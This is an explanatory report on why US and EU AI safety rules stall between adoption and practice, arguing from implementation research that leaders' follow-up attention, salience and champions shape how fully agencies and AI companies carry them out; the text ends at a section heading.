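# Leadership Attention and the Implementation of AI Safety Rules in Government

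## How a government rule becomes practice, and the AI safety rules at issue

Since 2019 the United States, the European Union and other governments have adopted rules on the safe use and development of artificial intelligence (AI). Some govern how public agencies use AI, and others apply to companies that build frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Governments adopt a rule when a president signs it or a legislature passes it. Implementation is the work that follows, until officials or firms do what the rule requires, and it can take years or stop partway. One explanation for the gap between adoption and practice is that officials act on a rule only while a leader keeps asking about it, so leaders' time limits implementation more than money or legal wording does.

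### From signature to daily conduct

In December 2020 Congress passed the AI in Government Act to make federal agencies' use of AI effective, ethical and accountable. A provision is a separate instruction within a law, order or memo, with its own responsible body and sometimes a deadline. One of the Act's provisions required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the president's office that oversees agencies' spending and management, to write a memorandum on how agencies should buy and use AI. The same provision then required each agency to write a plan for complying with the memorandum.

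Three years later, OMB had not issued the memorandum. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that agencies could not write their plans because the plans had to match it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the 94 government-wide AI requirements that were current in July 2025, describes the episode. Nobody could have told from the missing plans whether any agency was refusing to comply. OMB issued its memorandum, M-24-10, in March 2024. About a year later, under a new president, OMB replaced it with M-25-21, and agencies had to plan again.

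Most rules that a government makes for itself go through the same steps, starting with an instruction from Congress or the president. The instruction itself can cause a rule to stall later. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026 to deal with the cyber risks of advanced AI, required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, but the Treasury had not specifically requested money for one in the coming year's budget. The order also left its central term, "covered frontier model", undefined and gave officials 60 days to define it. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, lists both gaps.

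Central guidance comes next, usually from OMB. Implementation of the AI in Government Act stalled at this step. A smaller risk is that guidance arrives after agencies need it. Under M-25-21, agencies had to publish an AI strategy by 30 September 2025, but GAO records no due date for the template OMB was to give them.

Each agency's head and chief AI officer (a post that every agency must now fill) turn the guidance into procedures such as approvals, contract clauses and a yearly inventory of AI uses. An agency may lack the capacity to do this, meaning the staff, skills, money or legal powers. It may also produce a required document or make a required appointment without changing its conduct, which is called paper compliance.

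Procedure then has to reach the people who do the work, such as the contracting officer who buys an AI tool or the caseworker who relies on its output. This step is the hardest to see from outside. Congress has required OMB to run annual AI training for staff who manage programmes and buy technology, and to measure how many take part. Attendance is easy to count, but unless something goes wrong, central officials are unlikely to learn whether a contracting officer asks vendors harder questions after the training.

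Agencies can be uneven in carrying out even a trivial instruction. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and "AI" with "SI". The change needed no new expertise and very little money, and Trump cared about it enough to call people who did not use the new term "the enemy". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory, was using the new term by 24 November, as the title of its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) shows. Yet *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in early December that some agencies were still writing "AI". The case is limited evidence about safety rules, which require much more of agencies, but it does suggest that a president's signature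 alone does not ensure compliance, even when compliance is easy.

The last step is outside review. GAO, agencies' inspectors general, congressional committees and academic researchers can all compare what an agency has done with what the rule requires. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* includes a line-by-line tracker of one order's 150 requirements. Such reviewers can embarrass an agency but cannot order it to act. Of the 19 agencies that received GAO recommendations in December 2023, 16 had carried out none by July 2025. Reviewers also need access to officials and documents. OMB officials declined to meet GAO for its 2025 survey and did not respond to the draft. Forlini (2026) reported in August 2026 that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models and would share the details only with a select group of companies. Without the text,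 outsiders cannot easily check whether officials are following the framework.

### The instruments, and how easily each is undone

A government can put the same instruction into several legal forms, which differ in who can cancel them and how much trouble that takes.

A statute is the most durable kind of rule, since Congress can repeal one only by passing another. Some statutory duties do have an end date, though. In December 2022, Congress required OMB to make agencies keep AI inventories, but only for five years from February 2023. Statutes also limit what a president can do by order. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that Trump's renaming order left existing legal definitions of AI unchanged.

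An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the broadest American order on AI safety, on 30 October 2023. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. A new president from the other party does not always cancel earlier orders. Biden left in place the two AI orders from Trump's first term, 13859 and 13960, and in April 2025 OMB was still telling its council of chief AI officers to advance the principles in 13960.

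Executive orders have another weakness that matters more to implementation. Order 14409 ends with standard clauses that require agencies to act within existing law and available funds, and that give no one a right enforceable in court against the government (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). A citizen or company that loses out when an agency ignores the order therefore cannot sue under it. This leaves the president, and officials who can credibly speak for the president, as the main people able to insist that agencies follow it.

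An OMB memorandum is easier still to change. Trump called for a revision of M-24-10 in January 2025, and OMB issued a replacement by April. But a statute may require OMB to issue guidance. The AI in Government Act requires OMB to update its guidance to agencies by April 2027 and every two years after that until 2037. Each administration can therefore change what the guidance says but must keep some guidance in place unless Congress removes the requirement.

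Agency regulations, the detailed rules that departments make under powers from Congress, rank between statutes and orders. An agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons for its final rule. Repealing a rule requires much the same process. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court held that an agency must justify a repeal as it would a new rule. None of the American AI instruments considered here is a regulation in this sense. The EU's AI Act is called a regulation, but in EU law the word means legislation that binds directly in every member state. Only the EU's legislators can amend the Act, as they have done to postpone some of its duties.

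A voluntary accord is the least binding kind of rule. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed one at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he called it "morally binding" and that its text left open turning its steps into law later. Until that happens, a company can stop complying without breaking any law, and a future president can ignore the accord.

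A rule that is harder to cancel is not necessarily carried out more fully. The provision on agency plans had the strongest legal form available but produced nothing for three years. At least one agency was following the renaming order within two months, even though that order had a much weaker legal form.

### Rules for government and rules for AI companies

When a rule covers the government's own use of AI, the government both writes it and must follow it. A president needs no new law to tell agencies to list their AI systems or appoint a responsible officer, and the executive branch carries out the instruction itself. To set rules for companies, officials need either legal power over them, which generally comes from a statute, or the companies' consent.

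Order 14409 has parts of both kinds. It set 30-day deadlines for strengthening the cyber defences of federal systems, and it provided a framework that developers could choose to join. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had powerful enough cyber abilities to count as covered frontier models. A developer could ask whether its model qualified, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help to choose those partners. Under the order's express terms, none of this authorises compulsory licensing. Putting the framework into practice therefore takes a further step, because each company decides whether to use it after officials have built it. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined, and noted that compulsory testing before release existed only in proposed legislation.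 It also mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic, one of the leading developers, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government's dealings with these firms are therefore not purely consensual, even though the framework is voluntary.

The September accord leaves more of the implementation to the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Each is to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and form a board committee to review the auditor's findings. The accord is called both the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", the name Duball uses in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A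 new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, is to put the accord into operation. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may allow the industry to found a self-regulatory organisation to set standards.

Biden's Order 14110 is harder to classify. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, lists it as applying mainly to government in its entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the order's requirements were tasks for agencies, but some of those tasks concerned the testing of companies' models, and its first principle called for standardised evaluations of AI systems.

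Besides OMB and GAO, two institutions come up repeatedly. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Congress established in 1976, advises the president and coordinates research across agencies. It has nine of the 94 requirements in GAO's survey, and OMB has fifteen. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has agreements with companies to test their models before release. It replaced the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created in 2023, and has used the initials CAISSI since the renaming order. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026; Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements. By November, according to Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026), CAISSI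 had no head and was publishing no reports.

### The instruments by date

The dates below are when each rule was signed or issued, except for the EU AI Act, which is dated by the month it entered into force.

| Date | Instrument | Whose conduct it concerns | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Executive Order 13859 | US agencies | Launch an American AI Initiative to promote and coordinate investment in AI research |
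| December 2020 | Executive Order 13960 | US agencies | Set common principles for the design, purchase and use of AI in government |
| December 2020 | AI in Government Act | US agencies | Provide resources and guidance for effective, ethical and accountable use of AI |
| October 2023 (rescinded January 2025) | Executive Order 14110 | Mainly US agencies, partly AI companies | Coordinate a government-wide approach to safe and responsible AI |
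| March 2024 (replaced April 2025) | OMB memo M-24-10 | US agencies | Advance AI governance and innovation while managing the risks of agencies' AI use |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | Impose duties that rise with the risk of an AI system, with separate duties for general-purpose models |
| April 2025 | OMB memo M-25-21 | US agencies | Speed up agencies' use of AI, with rules on governance and public trust |
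| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | US agencies; AI companies that volunteer | Defend systems against AI-enabled attack and set up voluntary review of frontier models before release |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Six AI companies | Commit the companies to internal controls, external audits and board oversight |

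## What leadership attention, salience and a champion are

Because nobody can sue to enforce an order such as 14409, whether it is carried out depends a lot on who inside government keeps pressing for it. A leader may ask about it (leadership attention), voters and journalists may care about the subject (salience), or one determined official may refuse to let it drop (a champion). These often occur together, but anyone explaining why rules stall has to specify which one they mean.

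Leadership attention is the time that a senior official, or someone known to speak for that official, spends following up on a provision after its adoption. For example, it would include a call from the president's chief of staff to ask the Treasury about progress on the clearinghouse in Order 14409. It does not include time spent negotiating or announcing the provision.

Political salience is how much the public, press and politicians care about an issue at a given time. It is a property of a broad issue, such as AI or crime, and the rules on that issue may include dozens of provisions that few people outside government have heard of.

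A champion is a named person with authority or access who takes personal responsibility for a provision and pursues it. Holding the relevant post is not enough. A chief AI officer who files the yearly inventory on time and does nothing more has complied with the rule but is not its champion.

Attention is related to priority, support and resources but distinct from them. A minister can call a rule the top priority in a speech and then spend no time on it. Shiffman and Smith (2007), who study why HIV/AIDS receives so much more notice from leaders than malaria, define political priority as the degree to which leaders actively pay attention to an issue and back that attention with money, expertise and staff. The definition suits their subject, but it cannot be used to test whether a lack of attention limits implementation more than a lack of money, because it combines the two.

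Leadership attention is different from support and resources. Support means approval, and a minister who would defend a rule if asked may never ask about it. A leader can also spend hours on a rule they want to fail. If nobody has the staff to do a task, a leader's weekly questions about it won't get it done.

### Attention as a scarce resource

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave the idea that attention is scarce its best-known form in a 1971 essay on designing organisations. Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015) reprints the central passage, which compares information to rabbits. As rabbits multiply, lettuce runs short. Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it in the same way, so an organisation with more information has to ration attention more carefully. Simon concluded that a new office or computer system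 relieves managers only if it absorbs more information than it passes on.

Simon gave the example of a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind whenever world events picked up. The ministry bought much faster printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the foreign minister and others could read what they produced (Caulfield 2018, *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*). An aide who simply forwarded a full tracker of an order's requirements to a minister could overload the minister in the same way.

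The political scientist Karl Deutsch replied to Simon in the same 1971 session that attention involves much more than noticing. A person has to recognise what deserves attention, keep track of it, interpret it, choose a response, carry out the response, and learn from the result. This list helps to explain why signing a rule is a poor test of attention. A president who signs a rule has noticed a problem and chosen a response, but has yet to track the response and learn from it, which is most of implementation.

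Simon's later *Human Nature in Politics* (1985) traced the limit to the mind itself. The eye and ear take in many things at once, but deliberate thought handles only one or a very few, and short-term memory holds only about six familiar items. Switching between subjects widens this "bottleneck of attention" only modestly. Simon's political example was the oil shock, when attention moved from the environment to energy supply and changed public priorities for years. All of this concerns what people consider before they decide. It does not address whether subordinates need a leader's continued attention to carry out a decision already made.

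Governments partly escape the limit by dividing the work. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes thousands of issues being handled at once in "subsystems", communities of specialists who work out of the public eye. Congress and the presidency take up only the most prominent issues, one or a few at a time. Policy inside a subsystem changes in small steps, and large changes tend to come when an issue reaches Congress or the president. Even then, opponents often weaken a reform while leaders are deciding on it.

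*A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) tested this account on American budgets. If officials adjusted every programme a little each year in proportion to all the information they received, the yearly percentage changes would form a bell curve. Far more of the actual changes from 1947 to 2003 were close to the centre than a bell curve would predict, and a few were enormous, as one would expect if leaders neglect most programmes for years and then suddenly notice one. The evidence is indirect, because procedural obstacles to change push the figures towards the same shape. Budgets also record decisions to spend, and an agency may do little with the money.

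### How salience rises and falls

Anthony Downs proposed in 1972 that public interest in a domestic problem tends to pass through five stages. In the first, the problem exists but few people notice it. In the second, the public discovers the problem, becomes alarmed and is enthusiastic about solving it quickly. In the third, people realise what real progress would cost, and in the fourth, their interest gradually declines. In the fifth, the problem gets less attention than at its peak but more than before the public discovered it.

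Downs relied on his own perception of the environmental debate, while Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the cycle in data. They coded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. In the areas where they could compare both sides of the peak, activity averaged 66 per cent higher afterwards than before. Agencies therefore remain after public interest fades. It is harder to tell from such a count whether they go on doing what their founders intended, and Peters and Hogwood warn that a reorganisation can change the organisation chart without changing what the agencies do.

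Salience can jump without any new facts. Jones and Baumgartner note that policymakers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq but treated it as irrelevant until newspapers published the photographs. Salience can also rise among the press, the public and Congress at the same time. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named crime as the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on crime all increased. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues do not try to say which of the three measures of attention rose first. After 1968 the three stopped moving together, and specialists again handled crime policy.

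The political scientist John Kingdon called such a moment a window of opportunity. He used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who put their time and reputation into a proposal and wait for a window to push it through. A champion is similar but works mostly after the window has closed. The same person may do both jobs, but they require different skills. Passing a bill takes timing and persuasion, while getting it carried out can involve following up on other people's paperwork for two years.

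The period after the window matters because legislators often leave the details until then. When Congress passed the Dodd-Frank financial reform in 2010, one industry lobbyist estimated that the law had fixed no more than a quarter of the details. A consumer lobbyist expected to lose the advantage of public outrage once regulators took over. *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion* (Lavertu 2013) recounts this and examines 247 significant American laws from 1947 to 1992. By one measure, laws on issues that seldom interest the public contained 48 per cent more provisions handing decisions to agencies than laws on issues that usually do. The number of these provisions varied mainly from issue to issue and had little to do with how much attention an issue was getting when its law passed.

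### Three invented cases

Suppose a president signs an order on AI testing in front of the cameras and never asks about it again. The issue has salience that day, and perhaps for a week. The order has no leadership attention, because the president spends no time on it after signing, and it has no champion unless an official takes it up unprompted. At first it may look like an order with real follow-up, because officials do not yet know that the president will never ask about it. They will probably take easy, visible steps, such as naming a responsible officer. Work that needs several agencies to agree is likely to stop at the first dispute, because nobody will take the dispute to the president.

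Now suppose that a deputy unknown to the press chairs a weekly progress meeting on the same order for two years. The order has almost no salience. The deputy is a champion if the post carries enough authority or access to get answers. The meetings also count as leadership attention if the people in the room know that the deputy speaks for the minister. If the minister would not back the deputy in an argument, the attention is the deputy's alone, and other departments can safely send someone junior. With the minister's backing, the work will probably move slowly through the tedious steps, but it is likely to run into trouble if the deputy leaves or if it needs new money from a legislature that doesn't know about it.

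In the third case, the press covers AI safety every day and the minister is indifferent, so there is salience without attention or a champion. This is likely to produce statements, hearings and perhaps a new rule or office. It is likely to have much less effect on provisions already in force, since journalists rarely ask whether an agency has finished its compliance plan. This case is also the least stable of the three, because daily coverage may end the minister's indifference. Edwards and Wood found that presidents mostly react to media attention and world events, although in domestic policy they can sometimes turn others' attention to their own initiatives. If the minister did become interested, a researcher would find it hard to tell whether the press or the minister caused what happened next.

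If officials act because a leader follows up, the deputy's order should be the furthest along after two years, at least where the deputy speaks for the minister. But staffing could also explain that result, because a department that assigns a capable deputy to an order for two years probably also gives it staff.

### What researchers count

Speeches and signed orders are easy to date and count, and they show what leaders want the public to see. Counting them would rank the president in the first case above the deputy in the second, although the deputy matters more for implementation.

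Press counts record what editors choose to print. According to Lavertu, studies of delegation that rely on newspaper mentions measure what matters to policymakers and other elites. Lavertu prefers the Gallup poll's long-running question about the most important problem facing the nation. But because people name their top problem, a recession can push an issue down in the answers even if people care about it as much as before. The question is also far too broad to detect interest in a single provision.

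Diaries and meeting records are the closest measure of leadership attention as defined above, because they show who spent time on what, and when. But they are often confidential, and they miss phone calls and informal conversations. A diary entry also doesn't show whether the minister pressed for an answer or just sat through the item.

Researchers can instead ask officials directly. Surveys capture private follow-up that no document records, but they depend on memory, and an official whose project succeeded may remember more encouragement from above than there was. Van der Voet and Lerusse, in *Towards a behavioural theory of bureaucratic issue prioritization amidst political failure*, avoid some of this reliance on memory by using an experiment. They present senior officials in Dutch local government with issues that differ in, for example, who raised them and whether a formal target exists,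 and ask which ones the officials would put first. The method can isolate what makes an issue attractive to an official who has no clear instructions from politicians. But it measures choices on paper, and officials may choose quite differently at work.

### Whether champions cause implementation

Health care has the largest body of research on champions, because hospitals have long appointed enthusiasts to spread new practices. Santos, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of champions in implementing innovations in health care*, screened 7,566 records and found 35 quantitative studies of whether champions work. The results were clearest for whole organisations. In five of the seven studies that examined them, organisations with champions were more likely to adopt a new practice, programme or technology. Results for individual clinicians and patients were mixed or scarce.

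These studies can show association but seldom cause. Twenty-three of the 35 collected data at a single point in time, and only one was a cluster randomised trial, which assigns whole clinics to different treatments at random. When data come from a single point in time, a hospital may have both a champion and a high rate of adoption because it is well run. People may even step forward to champion a project after it is clearly succeeding. Santos and colleagues also combined results by counting how many studies found a significant effect, which gives a small benefit the same weight as a large one.

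Measurement is also crude. About 71 per cent of the studies recorded only whether a champion was present, so they would count a nurse who spent every Friday on the project the same as a doctor who only lent their name to it. This is a serious gap for government, because the useful question is what a champion has to do and with what authority.

Earlier reviews were more encouraging but rested on weaker or narrower evidence. Shea and Belden found in 2016 that 23 of 27 studies of health technology projects reported a positive effect from champions, but 24 of the 27 were qualitative. In 2021, Hall and colleagues found low-certainty evidence from three randomised trials that champions may help staff in long-term care homes follow guidelines. In those trials the champion was one part of a larger package.

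*Necessary but not sufficient* (Miech, Rattray and Damush, 2019) looks more closely at how champions matter. It follows stroke programmes at 11 American veterans' hospitals from 2012 to 2015, drawing on more than 300 interviews, and compares the combinations of conditions that went with success. It concludes that champions were necessary for success but not sufficient. The first finding might not hold in a larger group of hospitals, but the second is easy to believe, because a champion without staff or a willing management has little to work with.

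How far this applies to AI rules is uncertain. A hospital champion mostly persuades colleagues in the same profession and building. An official pursuing an AI provision may have to get another department, with its own minister and budget, to act, and there enthusiasm matters less than access to senior people.

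## The argument that attention is the bottleneck

The argument that leaders' attention limits implementation starts from this difficulty of getting another department to act. It has four premises.

1. Leaders have little time to follow up provisions that they have already adopted.
2. Some steps stop unless a leader, or someone known to speak for the leader, takes them. These include settling disputes between agencies, moving staff to a new task and overruling a refusal.
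3. AI safety provisions need many such steps.
4. Nothing else supplies those steps when leaders do not.

Together, the four claims are meant to show that leaders' time matters more than money or drafting. The claim about AI safety provisions has the least evidence, and the claim that nothing else supplies the steps is too strong as stated.

### Seventy agreements

The idea that ordinary approvals can stop a programme goes back to a failed jobs project in Oakland, California. *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published 1973) follows the US Economic Development Administration as it tried to create permanent jobs for minority workers. The agency would fund an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and a company leasing the terminal would expand and hire. The money was available, local people seemed to favour the project and there was little open conflict, but several years later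 almost nothing had happened. According to *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011), Pressman and Wildavsky blamed the everyday difficulty of getting many participants to give approvals and then stick to their agreements.

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 agreements that the project needed. If each has a 95 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all 70 succeed is 0.95 to the 70th power, or about 3 per cent. Even at 99 per cent for each agreement, the project is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed.

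Many federal programmes do work, so the calculation must leave something out. Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, pointed to persistence, among other things. An official who hears "no" can ask again. With one retry, an agreement fails only if both attempts fail, a 0.25 per cent chance (0.05 times 0.05). The chance of completing all 70 agreements then rises from 3 per cent to 84 per cent.

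| Chance at each of the 70 agreements | Chance that all 70 succeed |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent, one attempt | About one in six million |
| 95 per cent, one attempt | 3 per cent |
| 99 per cent, one attempt | 49 per cent |
| 95 per cent, with an equally good second attempt at half the steps | 15 per cent |
| 95 per cent, with a second attempt that works half the time | 17 per cent |
| 95 per cent, with an equally good second attempt at every step | 84 per cent |

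Leadership attention can be understood as what makes these second attempts more likely to work. A junior official can repeat a request with little effort, but an agency that refused because it would lose staff or authority will probably refuse again unless the second request comes from someone it cannot easily turn down. If a leader's backing raises the success rate of second attempts from 50 to 95 per cent, the figure in the table rises from 17 to 84 per cent.

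This need not take much of the leader's time. On average, only three or four of the 70 agreements fail at the first attempt, so the leader steps in three or four times per project. But a leader who reopens refusals at only half of the steps raises the chance of success to just 15 per cent. Splitting follow-up this way between two such projects would complete 0.3 of a project on average, while following up fully on one and ignoring the other would complete nearly 0.9. A leader short of time therefore does better to concentrate on a few provisions, which leaves almost no attention for the rest.

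These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate how often real programmes fail. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case. Multiplying them works only if every agreement is necessary and independent of the others. Agencies deal with one another for years, and one that needs a favour next month has a reason to agree today. Alexander suggested that successful implementation may require this kind of mutual dependence. O'Toole also notes that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted their theory to the Oakland story after telling it. A single failed project shows that small approvals can stop a programme, but not how often they do.

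### Which steps need a leader

*But Will It Work?* (Weaver, 2012) gives a checklist of where policies tend to stall, which helps separate steps that need a ruling from steps that need something else. A leader can do a lot about three of these problems. When a law's aims are vague, the officials carrying it out lose time arguing over what it means, or bend it towards their own goals. Agencies and ministers defend their territory and jobs, so responsibility may go to the most powerful body instead of the most suitable one. And an organisation may neglect a task outside its usual mission until it receives a strong signal from above.

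A ruling helps much less with the other problems. Weaver observes that implementers rarely get the time, people, technology or money a programme needs. Front-line staff may pursue their own aims instead of the programme's, and the people or firms a policy targets may lack the incentive or the information to comply.

Agencies can also settle many disputes by bargaining, without a leader. This weakens the premise, but less so for provisions that burden one agency for the benefit of others. The Treasury's vulnerability clearinghouse under Order 14409 may be such a provision. Other agencies might have little to offer the Treasury in return for its effort, in which case someone above them all would have to insist that it do the work.

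Leaders' attention can also do harm. Weaver warns that politicians may interfere in an agency's decisions for electoral reasons, especially when a decision is unpopular and an election is near. A minister who calls the officials testing a new AI model may want thorough tests, or may want a quick pass for a company in a marginal constituency. The argument therefore has to be limited to attention from leaders who want the provision to work.

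### A queue for rulings

Whether attention is scarce enough to matter depends on how many rulings provisions need. Suppose a government has 150 provisions, the number of requirements that Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) lists for Order 14110. Each provision needs a ruling every three weeks, or 50 a week in total, but the leader's office can issue only 20. If the office works strictly in order of priority, the top 60 provisions get every ruling they need and the other 90 get none. If a crisis cuts the office's output to 8 rulings a week, it can serve only the top 24. The provision ranked thirtieth then gets no rulings, although its staff, budget and wording have not changed.

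The office can turn to the provisions at the bottom once the top 60 need no more rulings, so they are not necessarily lost. If each provision needs 12 rulings, then at 20 rulings a week the first 60 provisions finish after 36 weeks and the next 60 after 72. Order 14110 lasted 64 weeks before Trump rescinded it, so on this schedule only the first group would have finished in time. Sharing the rulings equally would have been worse, because each provision would have received one ruling every seven and a half weeks and needed 90 weeks to finish. None would have been complete when the order ended.

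The numbers are made up, but the example shows how a shortage of attention can keep a rule from being implemented. Delay only postpones a provision unless the rule applies for a limited time or the people working on it leave while they wait, in which case the damage lasts.

### What deputies can and cannot do

Leaders can delegate rulings, which is a serious objection to treating their attention as scarce. In the invented government, the leader's office can handle 20 of the 50 weekly disputes, so the shortage would disappear if deputies settled the other 30. In the crisis, when the office can handle only 8 a week, deputies would have to settle 42.

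This works only if the losing side accepts the deputy's decision without appealing, which again depends on the leader's backing. If the leader reverses a few decisions, agencies will learn to appeal, and the disputes will return to the leader. Deputies can therefore greatly reduce the attention a leader has to give to disputes, but only if the leader spends some time supporting them.

Leaders may also neglect implementation because they have little incentive to follow up, rather than because they lack time. Weaver points out that decision-makers get credit for the actions they take and none for the implementation problems they avoid. A president with a free afternoon may prefer announcing a new AI order to asking what happened to the last one. Officials would see the same lack of follow-up whether the cause was weak incentives or a lack of time. But if incentives are the cause, freeing up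 the president's time would achieve little, because something more rewarding would fill it.

### How many rulings AI safety provisions need

Nobody appears to have counted the disputes that AI safety provisions cause, but there is evidence about the conditions that make disputes likely. Executive Order 14110 gave lead responsibility to more than 50 federal bodies and supporting roles to many others. Thirteen of its requirements applied to all agencies or to broad groups of them. It set deadlines for 72 per cent of the requirements, and nearly a fifth of those deadlines fell within 90 days. Many agencies therefore had to agree with one another at about the same time.

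Stanford HAI cautions that requirements vary greatly in scale and complexity. Writing a report may need no ruling, while setting a testing standard may need dozens. Safety provisions are probably among the harder ones when they depend on disputed terms, such as "covered frontier model" in Order 14409, whose definition affects several agencies and every leading developer.

Safety provisions may each need frequent rulings, but there may not be many of them. Stanford HAI puts 23 of the 150 requirements in Order 14110 under safety, security and reliability. The hypothetical office could handle 24 provisions in the middle of a crisis, so all 23 would fit if the leader ranked them first. A shortage of attention would hurt them only if they ranked below other business. That may well happen, since a president's office also deals with wars, budgets and many other orders, and 20 rulings a week on AI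 alone would be generous. But a president who put AI safety first could probably find the time.

### What else can do a leader's work

Some of Bowen's other tactics reduce the number of agreements a leader has to defend. Officials can combine several approvals into one package. If they turned Oakland's 70 agreements into ten packages, each with a 95 per cent chance of approval, the overall chance of success would be 60 per cent without any retries. A package might be harder to approve than a single request, which would lower the figure. Officials can also cut the policy down. A version that needed only 14 agreements would succeed about 49 per cent of the time. Bowen also recommends building a bandwagon, in which early agreements make later ones easier to get. Leaders may have to spend time on these choices at the outset, but this saves time throughout implementation.

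Deadlines also seem to help. Stanford HAI's earlier research on AI orders found that agencies verifiably carried out requirements with deadlines at a considerably higher rate than those without. But dated tasks may be easier for outsiders to check, and drafters may give dates to the easier tasks. A deadline also cannot decide which of two agencies is right, although a default penalty, a strict rule that takes effect if they miss the deadline, gives both a reason to settle.

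Outside scrutiny is another substitute for leadership attention. After Stanford's researchers published their first tracker in December 2022, they saw more agencies meeting their requirements and credited the added pressure. They had no comparison group, so the agencies might have improved anyway.

These substitutes make it hard to argue that only attention supplies the missing steps. It is easier to defend the weaker premise that, for many provisions, the substitutes do not supply enough of those steps. Courts will not enforce most American AI rules at a citizen's request, and GAO cannot settle disputes between agencies. Under this weaker premise, attention matters most for provisions whose drafters did not provide another way to break a deadlock.

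### When officials cannot tell whether a leader is watching

Besides making rulings, a leader can affect officials by seeming likely to notice their work. Halac and Prat (2016) studied this effect in *Managerial Attention and Worker Performance*, using a mathematical model of one manager and one worker. They treat attention as an asset that wears out. In their example, a chief operating officer meets regularly with the director of a division. The officer's main burden is learning enough about the division to recognise a good decision, rather than attending the meetings. This understanding lapses after a time as other business takes over, and the director cannot see directly when that has happened.

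In the model, the worker's effort equals μ × x × b, where μ is the speed with which an attentive manager notices good work, x is the probability the worker assigns to the manager being currently attentive, and b is the reward from recognition, which may be no more than the satisfaction of receiving it. Only an attentive manager can recognise good work, so each recognition resets x to 1. Afterwards x falls, because the manager's understanding may have lapsed and because a lapse seems more likely the longer the worker goes without recognition. The manager can restore her understanding at a fixed cost, and x is higher if the worker thinks she may have done so.

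Halac and Prat prove that the manager will not invest in restoring her understanding often enough to stop the decline in the worker's effort. If the worker were sure that she always restored it, he would work hard regardless, and she would have no reason to invest. So she does nothing for a while after each recognition and then starts to invest some of the time, while effort keeps falling. Eventually there is so little good work to recognise that investing seldom benefits her, and she does it less often. In their plotted numerical example, the manager lets her attention lapse only because the worker can't see it. If he could, it would produce extra output worth more than seven times its running cost, and she would always restore it.

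The result is different if an attentive manager mostly catches bad work. As effort falls, mistakes become more common, so a manager who pays attention is likely to catch one soon and show that she is watching. Her incentive to invest no longer shrinks as the worker's effort falls, and once she starts investing, effort stops falling. A leader who asks which deadlines agencies have missed may therefore keep officials working for longer than one who waits to congratulate them on progress.

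This is a theoretical result about one manager and one worker, and in its main version the worker cares only about the immediate reward. Officials who believe in a provision, or who expect a new government to cancel it, may behave differently. The manager in Halac and Prat's model also has only one task to follow, so the model does not cover how a leader chooses among 150 provisions.

If the model does apply to government, it strengthens the argument in one respect, because even a provision that needs no rulings can suffer when officials hear nothing for a year and reasonably conclude that nobody is interested. But it weakens the first premise, because it gives the shortage a different cause. The manager in the model could give more attention at any time, but gives too little because workers can't see it. More hours in a minister's week would not solve that. It might help more if the minister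 asked a question that only someone who had read the draft could ask, since that would show officials that the minister is following the work.

### What makes an input the bottleneck

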